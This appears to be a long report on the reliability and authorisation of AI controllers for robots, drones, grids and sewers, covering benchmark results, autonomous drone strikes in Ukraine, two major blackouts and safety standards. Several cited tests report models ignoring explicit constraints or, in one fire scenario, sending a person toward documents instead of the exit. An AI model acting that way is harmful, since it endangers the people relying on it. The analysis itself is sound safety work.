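The models were particularly bad at checking whether people had done what the models expected. In one task, the recipient had moved away from the place marked on the map, and no model noticed and asked where the person was. In another, the robot had to wait until someone confirmed taking the butter. The models waited for confirmation in 10% of runs, compared with 67% for people doing the same task. Grok 4 announced its delivery and returned to its dock six seconds later. An agent that made the same mistake at a power company might start the next switching step before a field crew had confirmed the last one.

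The robot also went down stairs. The models avoided stairs once the researchers told them the robot had wheels, but they often failed to recognise a staircase. Once, a model drove the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning, misjudged the movement and sent it over the edge.

Even successful results need careful interpretation. Claude Opus 4.1 completed 60% of its runs on a route-planning task, which Sharrock and colleagues attributed to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the target, through walls, and the failed attempts happened to nudge the robot around a corner. In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) found serious errors despite a high score. GPT-5 solved a map puzzle with some unknown squares in 93 of 100 trials, but in some of the failures it moved diagonally, which the instructions expressly prohibited.

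### Searching for failures on a power grid

Grid engineers regularly work out which equipment failures would overload the rest of the network. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested four language-model agents on this job, using a small simulated grid. The grid had 46 connections that could fail, giving 1,035 possible pairs of failures. An agent could run an exact calculation on 80 pairs and then had to submit the 20 it considered worst. The team repeated the test under eight patterns of demand and generation.

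GPT-5.5 was the best of the four agents, finding 30% of the true worst 20 on average. A script that checked the pairs with the most heavily loaded connections found 52%, and random choice found 8%. GPT-5.5 could have done better, because its tools included the script's ranking method, but it chose its checks badly. It still usually found something close to the single worst case. None of the agents used the tool they had for shifting generation to relieve overloads. The test left out voltage limits, which a real security study would have to include.

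Models have done better on other tests. In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026), the strongest agents scored close to the maximum on compact tasks from 41 families of power-engineering problems. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) asked agents 300 questions that required them to search two years of equipment data and thousands of documents, and the best agent scored 74.2%. Agents seem to do better on small, self-contained tasks than on those where they must decide where to look.

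### Running a grid or a sewer without a person

Closed-loop tests have mostly used models trained for a single purpose. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) tested controllers that reroute power around a simulated grid, counting how many of 100 scenarios the grid survived for three weeks. It survived 3 with no intervention, 37 with a controller trained by trial and error, and 59 with each of two simpler models that imitated that controller. Few real grids would fail this often if left alone, so the imitating models' 41 failures don't predict how often they would fail on a real network. A grid can also be dangerously overloaded in a scenario it survives. In one completed scenario, an imitating model briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. *RL2Grid* (2025) found that standard trial-and-error methods, even with added rules of thumb, were not nearly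 good enough to run complex grids for long periods.

Counting breached limits can also miss most errors. In *GridAnchor* (2026), a chain of AI agents without safeguards carried out about 38 actions per run based on hallucinated output, or more than two per simulated day. Yet only 0.07% of voltage readings across the network were outside the permitted band. Most of the wrong actions did no visible damage, so an operator who watched only the voltages would have had little warning of further errors.

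The most encouraging infrastructure result comes from a simulated sewer network in eastern China. In *From Rule-based to Agentic*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents control seven pumps during ten recorded storms. The existing rules start a pump when water in a storage tank reaches a set level. The agents also read official weather warnings, so they could empty the tanks before the rain arrived. They cut the combined volume of flooding and sewage overflow by between 69.1% and 90.6%, depending on the storm.

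A conventional optimisation program did better still in all ten storms, and in the worst one it let out only about half as much water as the agents did. But the program was unrealistically given unlimited computing time and complete knowledge of the water throughout the network, while the agents used measurements from 13 places.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the language model, because the old rules had no access to the weather warnings. A fixed rule such as "empty the tanks when an orange warning arrives" might have achieved much of the gain. Every storm in the test also had a matching official warning, so the results don't show how the agents would handle a false alarm or a storm that forecasters missed. Tian and colleagues did find that replacing phrases in the instructions with synonyms changed the results for all four language models they tried.

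*WaterAdmin* (2026) proposes a more cautious design for drinking-water networks. Language models would set targets, such as expected demand, and a specialised optimisation program would operate the pumps and valves. The paper objects to direct control by language models partly because they can take too long to respond.

### Why the best models are not on the drone

The most capable models run in data centres. A drone that depends on one has to send out its camera images and wait for instructions over a link that an enemy can jam. Running a more capable model on board takes more computing power, which means a heavier and more expensive chip that drains the battery faster. GovAI's study of drones in contested environments concludes that militaries will have to choose between a powerful model that depends on a vulnerable link and a weaker model on board.

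Small models respond quickly, but GovAI judges them unequipped for many complex battlefield decisions. Large models can weigh more of the context, but they have not yet proved reliable at this in changing conditions. GovAI expects sophisticated autonomy to appear first on remote computers and on small numbers of large, expensive aircraft, while cheap drones have more limited autonomy. It advises the US military to keep training many pilots.

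Park and colleagues' results illustrate the drawbacks of a small model. Their small, flight-trained model did best on the real drone, but when it had to command four simulated drones, each flown by another model, it succeeded in 3.3% of missions, compared with 93.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The small model also made its quick decisions while running on a data-centre graphics card, and it would probably be slower on a chip light enough for a drone. In *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025), the best pairing of small language and vision models completed only 40% of its missions.

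GovAI forecasts that models as capable as the current frontier will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years, if trends in hardware and efficiency continue. The forecast is only about size, so a model that fits could still fly the drone badly or too slowly. By the time such models fit, those in data centres will have improved as well.

### How far newer models change the picture

By December 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all released stronger models than those tested here. The *Butter-Bench* results are the most dated because they come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, which are several releases old. Newer models have also overtaken Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 from the mission test, GPT-5.5 from the grid test, and even Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5.

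The best current models would therefore probably score higher than those above, perhaps much higher. In Navaratnarajah and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 8.9% of missions and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly four times as many.

A newer model isn't always safer. Han and colleagues described a fire to models and asked which way a person should go, with important documents elsewhere in the building as a distraction. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the exit in all 100 trials. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the exit in 67 and sent the person to the documents in 32. Speed can also matter more than general ability. GPT-5 was the oldest of the leading models in Park and colleagues' test, but it beat Claude Opus 5 on moving targets because it answered in half the time. An operator who switches a planner to a better model can't assume that the old test results still hold.

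### What simulation leaves out

Navaratnarajah and colleagues warn that good results in their simulator don't mean a model is ready for real flight, and that the simulator doesn't capture sensor noise, moving obstacles or hostile interference. These are among the conditions most likely to leave a planner with false information about its situation.

Short tests can miss rare failures. Han and colleagues calculated that a model that succeeds in all 100 trials could still have a true failure rate of about 3.6%. At that rate, a drone that made 1,000 similar decisions a day would get about 36 of them wrong. Long-term operation is even harder to assess. Park and colleagues' simulated flights lasted at most five minutes, and tests on ten separate storms don't show what happens as sensors get dirty and engineers replace pumps over several years. The study of 164 French treatment plants is better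 evidence about long-term operation because the AI there ran real equipment.

Simulators are usually defended as the only safe place to test rare failures, and this is a strong argument for using them. Nobody would deliberately knock out two major power lines to see how an agent copes, and nobody can order an extreme storm. A simulator can repeat both thousands of times, under identical conditions for every model. But simulated results don't necessarily carry over to real equipment. Park and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.57 between simulated and real success rates. The small flight-trained model ranked below Gemini and Claude in their simulator but first in real flights.

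Simulation is therefore better at exposing faults than at ruling them out. If a planner flies into a simulated door frame, engineers should fix the fault before it flies indoors, but avoiding the frame shows only that the planner can cope with the hazards somebody thought to include. Sharrock and colleagues found the problem with stairs by accident, and Amazon learned about dust by flying in Arizona. Once engineers know about such a hazard, they can add it to the simulator and test every later version against it.

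## How a wrong decision becomes physical damage

When a planner flies a simulated drone into a door frame, someone restarts the run. On real equipment, the harm from a mistake depends mainly on four things: what the system can physically do, how fast the error takes effect, whether anyone can reverse it, and how many units make the same error.

The damage a wrong decision can cause is limited by what the equipment under the software's control can physically do. Aeration software that misjudges the oxygen in a tank can waste electricity or let polluted water into a river, but it can't burst the tank. MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX, could move the stabiliser far enough to bring the aircraft down. Advisory software controls no equipment, but it can contribute to any damage that an operator who trusts it is able to cause.

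A wrong decision is harder to stop when it takes effect faster than people can notice and respond. Staff who check a treatment plant twice a day may catch a slow drift in its settings, but an error in the last seconds of a drone's flight leaves far less time. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, diverted at the last minute and struck a pile of debris. If people had been sheltering behind the debris, nobody would have had time to call the drone off.

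Some errors are easier to reverse than others. An operator can usually reopen a valve that software closed by mistake, but nobody can undo an explosion. Many infrastructure failures are only partly reversible. Operators can restore power after an outage, but a patient whose home ventilator stopped may have died by then.

Software is easy to copy, so many drones can share the same flaw, and the damage can grow with their number. A drone that mistakes trucks for tanks may hit one truck, but a thousand drones running the same model could all make that mistake on the same day.

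### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Two reports from the war in Ukraine describe drones that killed people after choosing targets without an operator. The earlier event became public in June 2026, when Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a one-off test roughly two years before. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) relays his account that ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. After about ten minutes, he said, they switched to "Terminator mode", in which onboard AI searched for targets and attacked them. The drones had no video or control link, so no human was involved from then on.

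Piloted drones later inspected the area and found, in Kokhanovskyy's words, "a couple of soldiers, one truck". No footage shows the strikes, so the claim that a machine chose the targets rests on two inferences. The first is that these drones, rather than artillery or some other drone, killed the soldiers, which is hard to be sure of on an active front. The second is that software picked the soldiers out, which follows fairly directly if the drones really had no link.

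Both inferences depend on Kokhanovskyy's word. He has a commercial interest in autonomous drones, and he said he would love to work without Ukraine's ban on letting them make the final decision to strike. But he was describing something that Ukraine's current rules forbid, so he is less likely to have invented it. The defence ministry did not comment. Small Wars Journal considers official confirmation unlikely and notes that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video to check.

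Some later accounts claim more than this evidence supports. The summary of OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, is marked as AI-generated and calls the test the first confirmed case of AI systems killing people in combat. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) more accurately treats the interview as the most compelling evidence so far.

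Nothing suggests that the drones attacked the wrong people, but nobody could have known if they had. Kokhanovskyy said they would kill everything they saw in the area. That would presumably include a medic, or a soldier trying to surrender. The only safeguard he described was the choice of area, so any judgement about who might be there had to come before launch.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

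The second case has more physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap mass-produced attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Russian operators had directed the drone to the station, and its software chose the exact target on the final approach. Developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks.

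All of this comes from an investigation by The New York Times, which relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, sets out their reasons for thinking that no pilot was involved:

- The Molniya drones that struck the city carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
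- Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules inside the drones. These are small computers, costing a few hundred dollars, that can run vision software.
- The module's data was not encrypted. The experts could see terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone was to recognise and attack.

These clues differ in strength. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) notes that a missing antenna wouldn't settle the question, because a simple autopilot can fly to preset coordinates without one. The computer is somewhat stronger evidence, but a drone could use it just to match terrain images and stay on course. The code for recognising targets is by far the strongest evidence, because a drone that only flew to coordinates wouldn't need it.

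Even so, the code shows the drone's capabilities but doesn't establish what it did in its last seconds. Meduza points out that the newspaper's reporters photographed modules in the wreckage of two other drones, and that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Nvidia confirmed only that the modules in the photographs were its own. The evidence that Russia is testing drones of this type with self-targeting software is strong, but it is somewhat weaker for this particular flight, and it comes mainly from one side in the war.

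People also differ on what they call a first. Bondar, the Center for Strategic and International Studies analyst, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports a slightly broader view among experts, that these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

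The three people were probably killed by an error in obstacle avoidance, not target recognition. According to DroneXL, the drone failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and detonated near a group of people sheltering there. Better recognition of propane tanks would not have saved them. Better obstacle avoidance might have, but the drone would then have gone on to hit fuel tanks at a petrol station in a city, possibly killing more people. The danger at the petrol station came from the goal the drone's operators gave it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), who cites both cases in arguing for a treaty in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

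### 2003: nearly two hours with a false picture

Infrastructure often fails in stages, and seldom through a single explosion. One piece of equipment stops working, the rest have to carry its load, and some of them fail in turn. Two blackouts show how this works, though investigators named no AI system among the causes of either.

On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which the two governments set up to investigate. It began in Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy. According to the task force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, the company's reliability operator was already worried about low voltage at 13:13 and asked for support. The Eastlake power plant shut down unexpectedly at 13:31, which left the network weaker but still manageable.

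At 14:14 the alarm program in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working. IT World Canada describes it as a key program that gave operators visual and audible signs of events on their part of the grid. The staff didn't know it had failed, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was normal. Between 15:05 and 15:41 three high-voltage lines shut down after touching trees that FirstEnergy had not trimmed. Just before 16:06 the company lost another line, Sammis-Star. According to EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*, this loss closed the main route for power from eastern to northern Ohio and put unsustainable loads on neighbouring lines. The cascade of outages through eight states and Ontario was largely over by 16:13.

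The alarms failed almost two hours before the Sammis-Star line was lost. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators found FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area. But no operator cuts off thousands of homes without good reason to believe the grid is in danger, and the alarms that should have provided that reason were not working.

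NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of the body responsible for grid reliability in North America, attributes the blackout to the decisions, actions and failures to act of the people and organisations involved, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. This seems right but incomplete. People decided how often to trim the trees and whether anything would warn them if the alarm system failed, but the software also mattered, because the same people would very likely have acted differently with working alarms.

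The alarm program had stopped running rather than reasoned badly. An AI that summarises alarms could give operators the same false picture while running as built, for example by ranking the loss of a line as unimportant. Operators might find this harder to notice than a stopped program, because the screen would keep filling with sensible-looking text. This could happen even if the AI had no connection to any breaker and a person approved every action.

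### 2025: a cascade in 24 seconds

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut off all of continental Spain and Portugal, where more than 50 million people live. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, calls it the most severe on the continent's power system in over 20 years. The operators in 2003 had time but a false picture. In 2025 the final stage moved too fast for even a perfectly informed operator. These are the main times from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026):

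| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30 | Voltage begins to vary significantly |
| 12:32:57 | Generators in Granada supplying 355 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:16 | Generators in Badajoz supplying 727 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:17 | Generators in five provinces supplying 928 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

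The three generator losses add up to 2,010 MW, only about 8% of the 25,638 MW of demand that Digital Substation reports Spain lost. Portugal lost another 5,900 MW. In both countries, this was the entire national demand.

Rising voltage caused this multiplication. Some of the power in an alternating-current grid, called reactive power, flows back and forth without doing useful work. A surplus of it raises voltage, and equipment that absorbs it brings voltage down. Many Spanish generators were absorbing reactive power that morning. When voltage got too high, their protection systems disconnected them, as designed. The disconnected generators stopped absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

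Spain's grid also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, which operators switched by hand. They had disconnected some earlier, when swings on the grid pushed voltage down, and by 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. They had no time to connect the rest. Both countries' automatic defence plans cut off customers, which is the normal remedy when generation falls short. Cutting them off could not stop a blackout caused by high voltage, because lightly loaded lines tend to raise voltage further.

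An AI that asked for approval of each action would have been too slow to help in those 24 seconds. One that acted alone could have reduced or worsened the problem, because switching on a shunt reactor lowers voltage and disconnecting a generator that is absorbing reactive power raises it. The useful human decisions came earlier, in the two hours after voltage began to vary and in the years when engineers chose the protection settings. ENTSO-E's panel found that many of those settings departed from the requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid.

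Restoring the grid took far longer than losing it. Engineers first had to start power stations without power from the grid and build small live networks around them. Power Peak Digest reports that Spain had eight such networks by 15:30, after some failed attempts. Portugal's transmission system was fully restored at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at 04:00. Restoring power reverses a blackout but not the harm people suffered during it.

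Neither blackout shows how often AI damages infrastructure, and utilities' records may not show it either. The expert in Wilden's article thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done. If that is right, an investigator might well attribute an AI's mistake to equipment or the operator. A short list of known cases would therefore be weak evidence that these systems are safe.

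### One flaw in a thousand drones

A common-cause failure happens when many units fail together because they share a model, a sensor type or a data source. It differs from a cascade, in which one unit's failure puts strain on the next.

Suppose a company flies 1,000 drones on a mission. In fleet A, each drone has an independent 0.1% chance of failing. In fleet B, all the drones run the same software, and there is a 0.1% chance that the day's conditions trigger a flaw that brings them all down. The expected loss for either fleet is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 drone, but fleet A is very unlikely to lose more than five drones, while fleet B could lose all 1,000 at once.

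| | Fleet A: independent failures | Fleet B: one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per mission | 1 drone | 1 drone |
| Chance of losing none | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| Chance of losing 10 or more | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

In practice, Fleet A will never lose everything, but Fleet B has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once over 1,000 missions.

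Fleet B will also tend to look safer until then. Over 100 missions, fleet A would lose about 100 drones if the company kept replacing them, whereas fleet B would have a 90% chance of losing none. A regulator who compared the two records would probably make the mistake of approving fleet B.

Real fleets lie somewhere between the two. Reliability engineers often describe them with a "beta factor", the share of each unit's failures that comes from a common cause. If that share were 10%, each drone would still have about a 0.1% chance of failing, but the chance of losing all of them together would be 0.01% per mission, or roughly once in 27 years for a fleet that flies every day. Making the individual drones more reliable would lower this figure only if it also removed some of the shared causes.

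Failures that happen all at once sometimes do more harm than the same number spread over time. A parcel company might not care much whether it loses 1,000 drones over several years or in one afternoon, provided they fall in empty fields. But a hospital can treat one injured person a day much more easily than 1,000 at once. Power grids are an extreme case, because operators keep enough spare capacity to cover the loss of one large power station, but not most of the stations on the grid.

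Small versions of this have already happened. The two Amazon drones in Arizona hit the same crane because both relied on the same outdated information that the route was clear. The two 737 MAX crashes came from one rule installed on every aircraft of the type. Spain's blackout was mainly a cascade, but shared design contributed to it, because none of the renewable plants that kept a fixed ratio between useful and reactive power adjusted when voltage rose.

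Different military drones may also come to share flaws. DroneXL reports that Ukrainian investigators have tied the Jetson Orin module to four families of Russian weapons, including a cruise missile. These weapons may run different software, so using the same computer does not necessarily give them the same flaws. But Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian adviser, wrote in July 2026 that Russia was using an earlier drone, the V2U, to train its neural network. If Russia then copies that network to the mass-produced Molniya, it will copy the network's mistakes too.

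### The errors that automation prevents

People also cause disasters, and automation prevents some of them. Nobody at FirstEnergy disconnected part of Cleveland in time, and a program with working sensors and a clear rule might have done so. In Spain, the reactors that could have lowered the voltage were off and had to be switched on manually. Keeping a person in charge of every action would also harm people, and that harm is easy to overlook because no machine caused it.

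This is a good argument for automation, but only sometimes for AI. A fixed rule could switch on a reactor whenever voltage passes a limit, without any learned model. To show that a control room needs AI, a vendor would have to compare the AI with the best simple automation available, as well as with a tired operator.

A fair comparison would also count harm against exposure, such as injuries per 100,000 flight hours or hours of lost supply per year of operation. In Zaporizhzhia, the death rates for self-targeting and piloted drones can't be compared, because nobody has published how many of the strikes on petrol stations involved self-targeting drones. The city's acting mayor told CNN, according to DroneXL, that Russian drones hit petrol stations 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July, killing four people. Three of those deaths were presumably the ones on 6 July, so the raw numbers might make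 self-targeting drones seem far deadlier than piloted ones. But local officials also believe that Russia has concentrated its autonomous tests on petrol stations, so some of the other 53 strikes may have involved self-targeting drones too.

The AI and the people must also face equally difficult conditions. If an AI hands over when conditions get difficult, as the French aeration software can when it loses its connection, its record will look excellent and the record of whatever takes over will look poor. A comparison avoids this if it covers whole periods, including the handovers, at sites with the AI and at similar sites without it.

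The average rate of harm is not enough either. In the two drone fleets, a thousand copies of one model may make the same mistake together, which a thousand pilots are unlikely to do. Human errors are not fully independent, though, because pilots share training and procedures, and everyone in FirstEnergy's control room depended on the same alarms, which did not sound. The comparison should therefore include the worst plausible day under each arrangement. A few years of accident records are unlikely to contain that day, so testers would have to look for it by giving every unit the same false reading or faulty update and counting how many fail.

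## Authorisation and the evidence it needs

Authorisation is a decision, by someone entitled to make it, that an AI controller may do a stated thing under stated conditions. The decision can cover a design, an operator, a type of operation or a single action. The table shows all four for a delivery drone and a grid controller that switches shunt reactors, which are coils that lower voltage.

| Object of the decision | Delivery drone | Grid controller |
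|---|---|---|
| A design | This model of drone, with this version of its software | This program, connected to this make of switchgear |
| An operator | A parcel company with trained staff and a maintenance plan | A transmission company with a staffed control room |
| A type of operation | Daytime deliveries over one suburb in light wind | Switching reactors at twelve named substations, except during recovery from a blackout |
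| A single action | Lowering this parcel into this garden now | Connecting this reactor now |

Permission at one level doesn't imply permission at the next. A well-designed drone is still dangerous if its owner never checks the batteries, so approving the design doesn't settle who may fly it. A competent company may have permission to fly over a suburb but not over a full stadium. Even on an approved delivery, the drone mustn't release a parcel while a child is standing where it would land. Similarly, a sound grid program needs an owner who can supervise it, and a capable owner may have permission to use it only at twelve substations. Even there, the program mustn't connect a reactor while a repair crew is working on it.

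Eide and Holt (2026) propose a similar separation for robots in *ARC-2*, a draft from the company Wybe Labs. They would have assessors check the underlying model, then certify what the whole system can do, and only then decide which tasks and places it may work in. Hernandez, Harris and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the black box* that drones with identical hardware and AI raise different legal and ethical questions depending on where people use them.

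Under closed-loop control, nobody approves individual actions, so whoever authorises a type of operation also authorises thousands of future actions that no one has seen. The conditions of the authorisation have to rule out the bad ones in advance. To protect the repair crew, for example, they could require a lock on the reactor that the software cannot override.

Buyers should also check what a certificate covers. In August 2026 TÜV Rheinland (2026), a German certification company, announced its first certificate under ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI in road vehicles. The certificate covers the management processes of a development centre at the carmaker Dongfeng. It is useful evidence of how the centre works, but not approval of any particular car.

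### Safety cases and integrity levels

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the delivery drone, the main claim might be that flights over the suburb will seriously injure someone less than once in ten million flight hours. The company could argue that the drone rarely comes down unexpectedly, and that it would rarely hit anyone if it did. Flight records and motor tests would support the first part, and a population map the second. Setting the argument out like this lets a reviewer challenge a particular step. For example, the map might show where people sleep, while the drone flies during the day, when the school playground is full.

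AI makes safety arguments harder to write. These arguments have traditionally relied on proving that a system behaves predictably and that this behaviour is safe across all its functions, according to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the IET, a British engineering institution. AI developers use very different methods from those in conventional safety standards, so they need other arguments. The guide proposes ten "pillars" for these, including data, security, human factors and maintenance, but says the profession has no agreed norms yet.

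The main general standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It grades safety functions, such as closing a gas valve when pressure gets too high, by safety integrity level (SIL). Each level has two failure bands, one for functions needed no more than once a year and one for functions in frequent or continuous use.

| Level | Chance of failing when called on (once a year or less) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
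|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a safety function, not to the whole plant. At a chemical plant, for example, the function that closes the gas valve could be SIL 2 while the software that plans production has no SIL.

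Engineers can estimate how often a relay will stick because they have records of many relays. Software doesn't wear out, but its flaws are there from the start and cause a failure when a particular input triggers them. IEC 61508 therefore relies heavily on how people develop and check the software, through written requirements, reviews and tests. This suits a program that an engineer can read, but reviewers can't learn much from reading the millions of numbers inside a neural network.

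### What the standards say about AI in safety functions

IEC 61508 contained no usable information on AI, and its revision was not going to add any, according to KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, by a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work. Experts from the AI and functional-safety committees wrote a separate document instead, ISO/IEC TR 5469. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. It sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the safety function:

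| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make its decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety system without making automatic decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 and B2 | A tool for developing the safety system, with (B1) or without (B2) automatic decisions in the function it helps develop |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
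| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough to have no effect on it |

It also sorts the technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but extra methods can make up the difference. No known methods are enough for Class III. Deep learning models will more likely fall into Class II or III, though the ordinary code that runs them can be Class I.

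The advice combines the two scales. At level D, any class of AI is acceptable under existing safety concepts, and the AI may keep learning while in service. At levels A to C, the AI must stop learning before deployment, and when the document came out in 2024 there was no known way to make Class III technology safe enough. Neural networks can therefore still be used in safety functions, but a developer has to show that the particular network belongs in Class II.

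This document is guidance and contains no requirements, as Ladkin (2024) explains in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, although courts may still treat it as a sign of what the profession considers good practice. Ladkin also objects that it describes AI as a store of knowledge that conventional software consults, for example to get a prediction. That description doesn't fit an adaptive controller like the one NASA tested on an MD-11 airliner, in which a neural network turned the pilots' ordinary steering into engine thrust commands and kept learning in flight. Ladkin concedes that the document allows for outputs other than predictions, so the mismatch may be smaller than it seems. But the objection matters for drones in which a neural network controls the motors directly.

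A successor with actual requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards body, describes the first part as requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and for AI as a development tool. DIN lists a second part with guidance on the same subjects, and the third part will contain examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The requirements are meant for use alongside existing safety standards, so they won't replace IEC 61508.

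### How many hours of testing it takes

A developer who can't explain how a network works could try to show that it is reliable by running it for a long time. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*rT*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, a tester needs a run so long that a system with rate *r* would get through it without failing only 5% of the time:

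e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln(20) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | With one unit | With 1,000 units running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

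One failure during the test raises the requirement from about 3/*r* to about 4.7/*r*. The last column is also optimistic because it treats every unit's hours as independent evidence. A thousand drones flying through the same dry week would log 168,000 hours without being tested in rain.

Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, examined several ways round this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One is to fix each bug as it appears and predict the final failure rate from the trend. They fitted such a trend to one experimental program and found that 23 bugs would have to be fixed before the predicted chance of failure in a ten-hour mission fell to one in a billion. Finding the last of these bugs alone would take about 340,000 years.

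Redundancy is another possible way to avoid very long tests. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system follows the majority. If the program runs once a second and the versions fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If the failures aren't independent, its chance of failing in any given hour could be as high as 1%. The tester would have to measure how often two versions fail together, which takes as long as testing a single very reliable program. An experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, is also good evidence against assuming independence. When 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Two AI models trained on similar data may well have the same problem.

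Systems that take inputs less often can be tested in less time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system taking ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to reach their target. One that takes a single input a day would need only 1.3 years, if each test took a tenth of a second. So a program that recommends oxygen settings twice a day is much easier to test than a flight controller. However, someone still has to decide whether each answer was right, and the test inputs have to resemble real conditions at the plant.

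*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) also concluded that testing can't confirm such extreme reliability in advance. A clean record is weak evidence about the distant future. For example, someone who starts out thinking every failure rate equally plausible, then sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly at SIL 4, even though another part of the standard recognises how hard it is to show very high reliability that way.

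None of this proves that the software is unsafe. Strigini (2025) observed at a workshop that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe, even though nobody could have shown by testing that its software would be. Strigini advises writing out the probability argument in full, which often reveals that a claim is outlandish but that a more modest version could be proved with some additional evidence. A large drone fleet could demonstrate a rate of one in 100,000 hours, but not one in a billion.

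### What happens when the model changes

The formula applies to one fixed program. A retrained model has its own failure rate, so the old version's hours do not count towards the new one's. Engineers can often trace which functions a change affects in a conventional program, but in a neural network the same numbers may help to recognise both cranes and trees, so training it on more cranes could make it worse at recognising trees. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition likewise says that the behaviour of AI that keeps improving in service gradually moves away from what testers examined.

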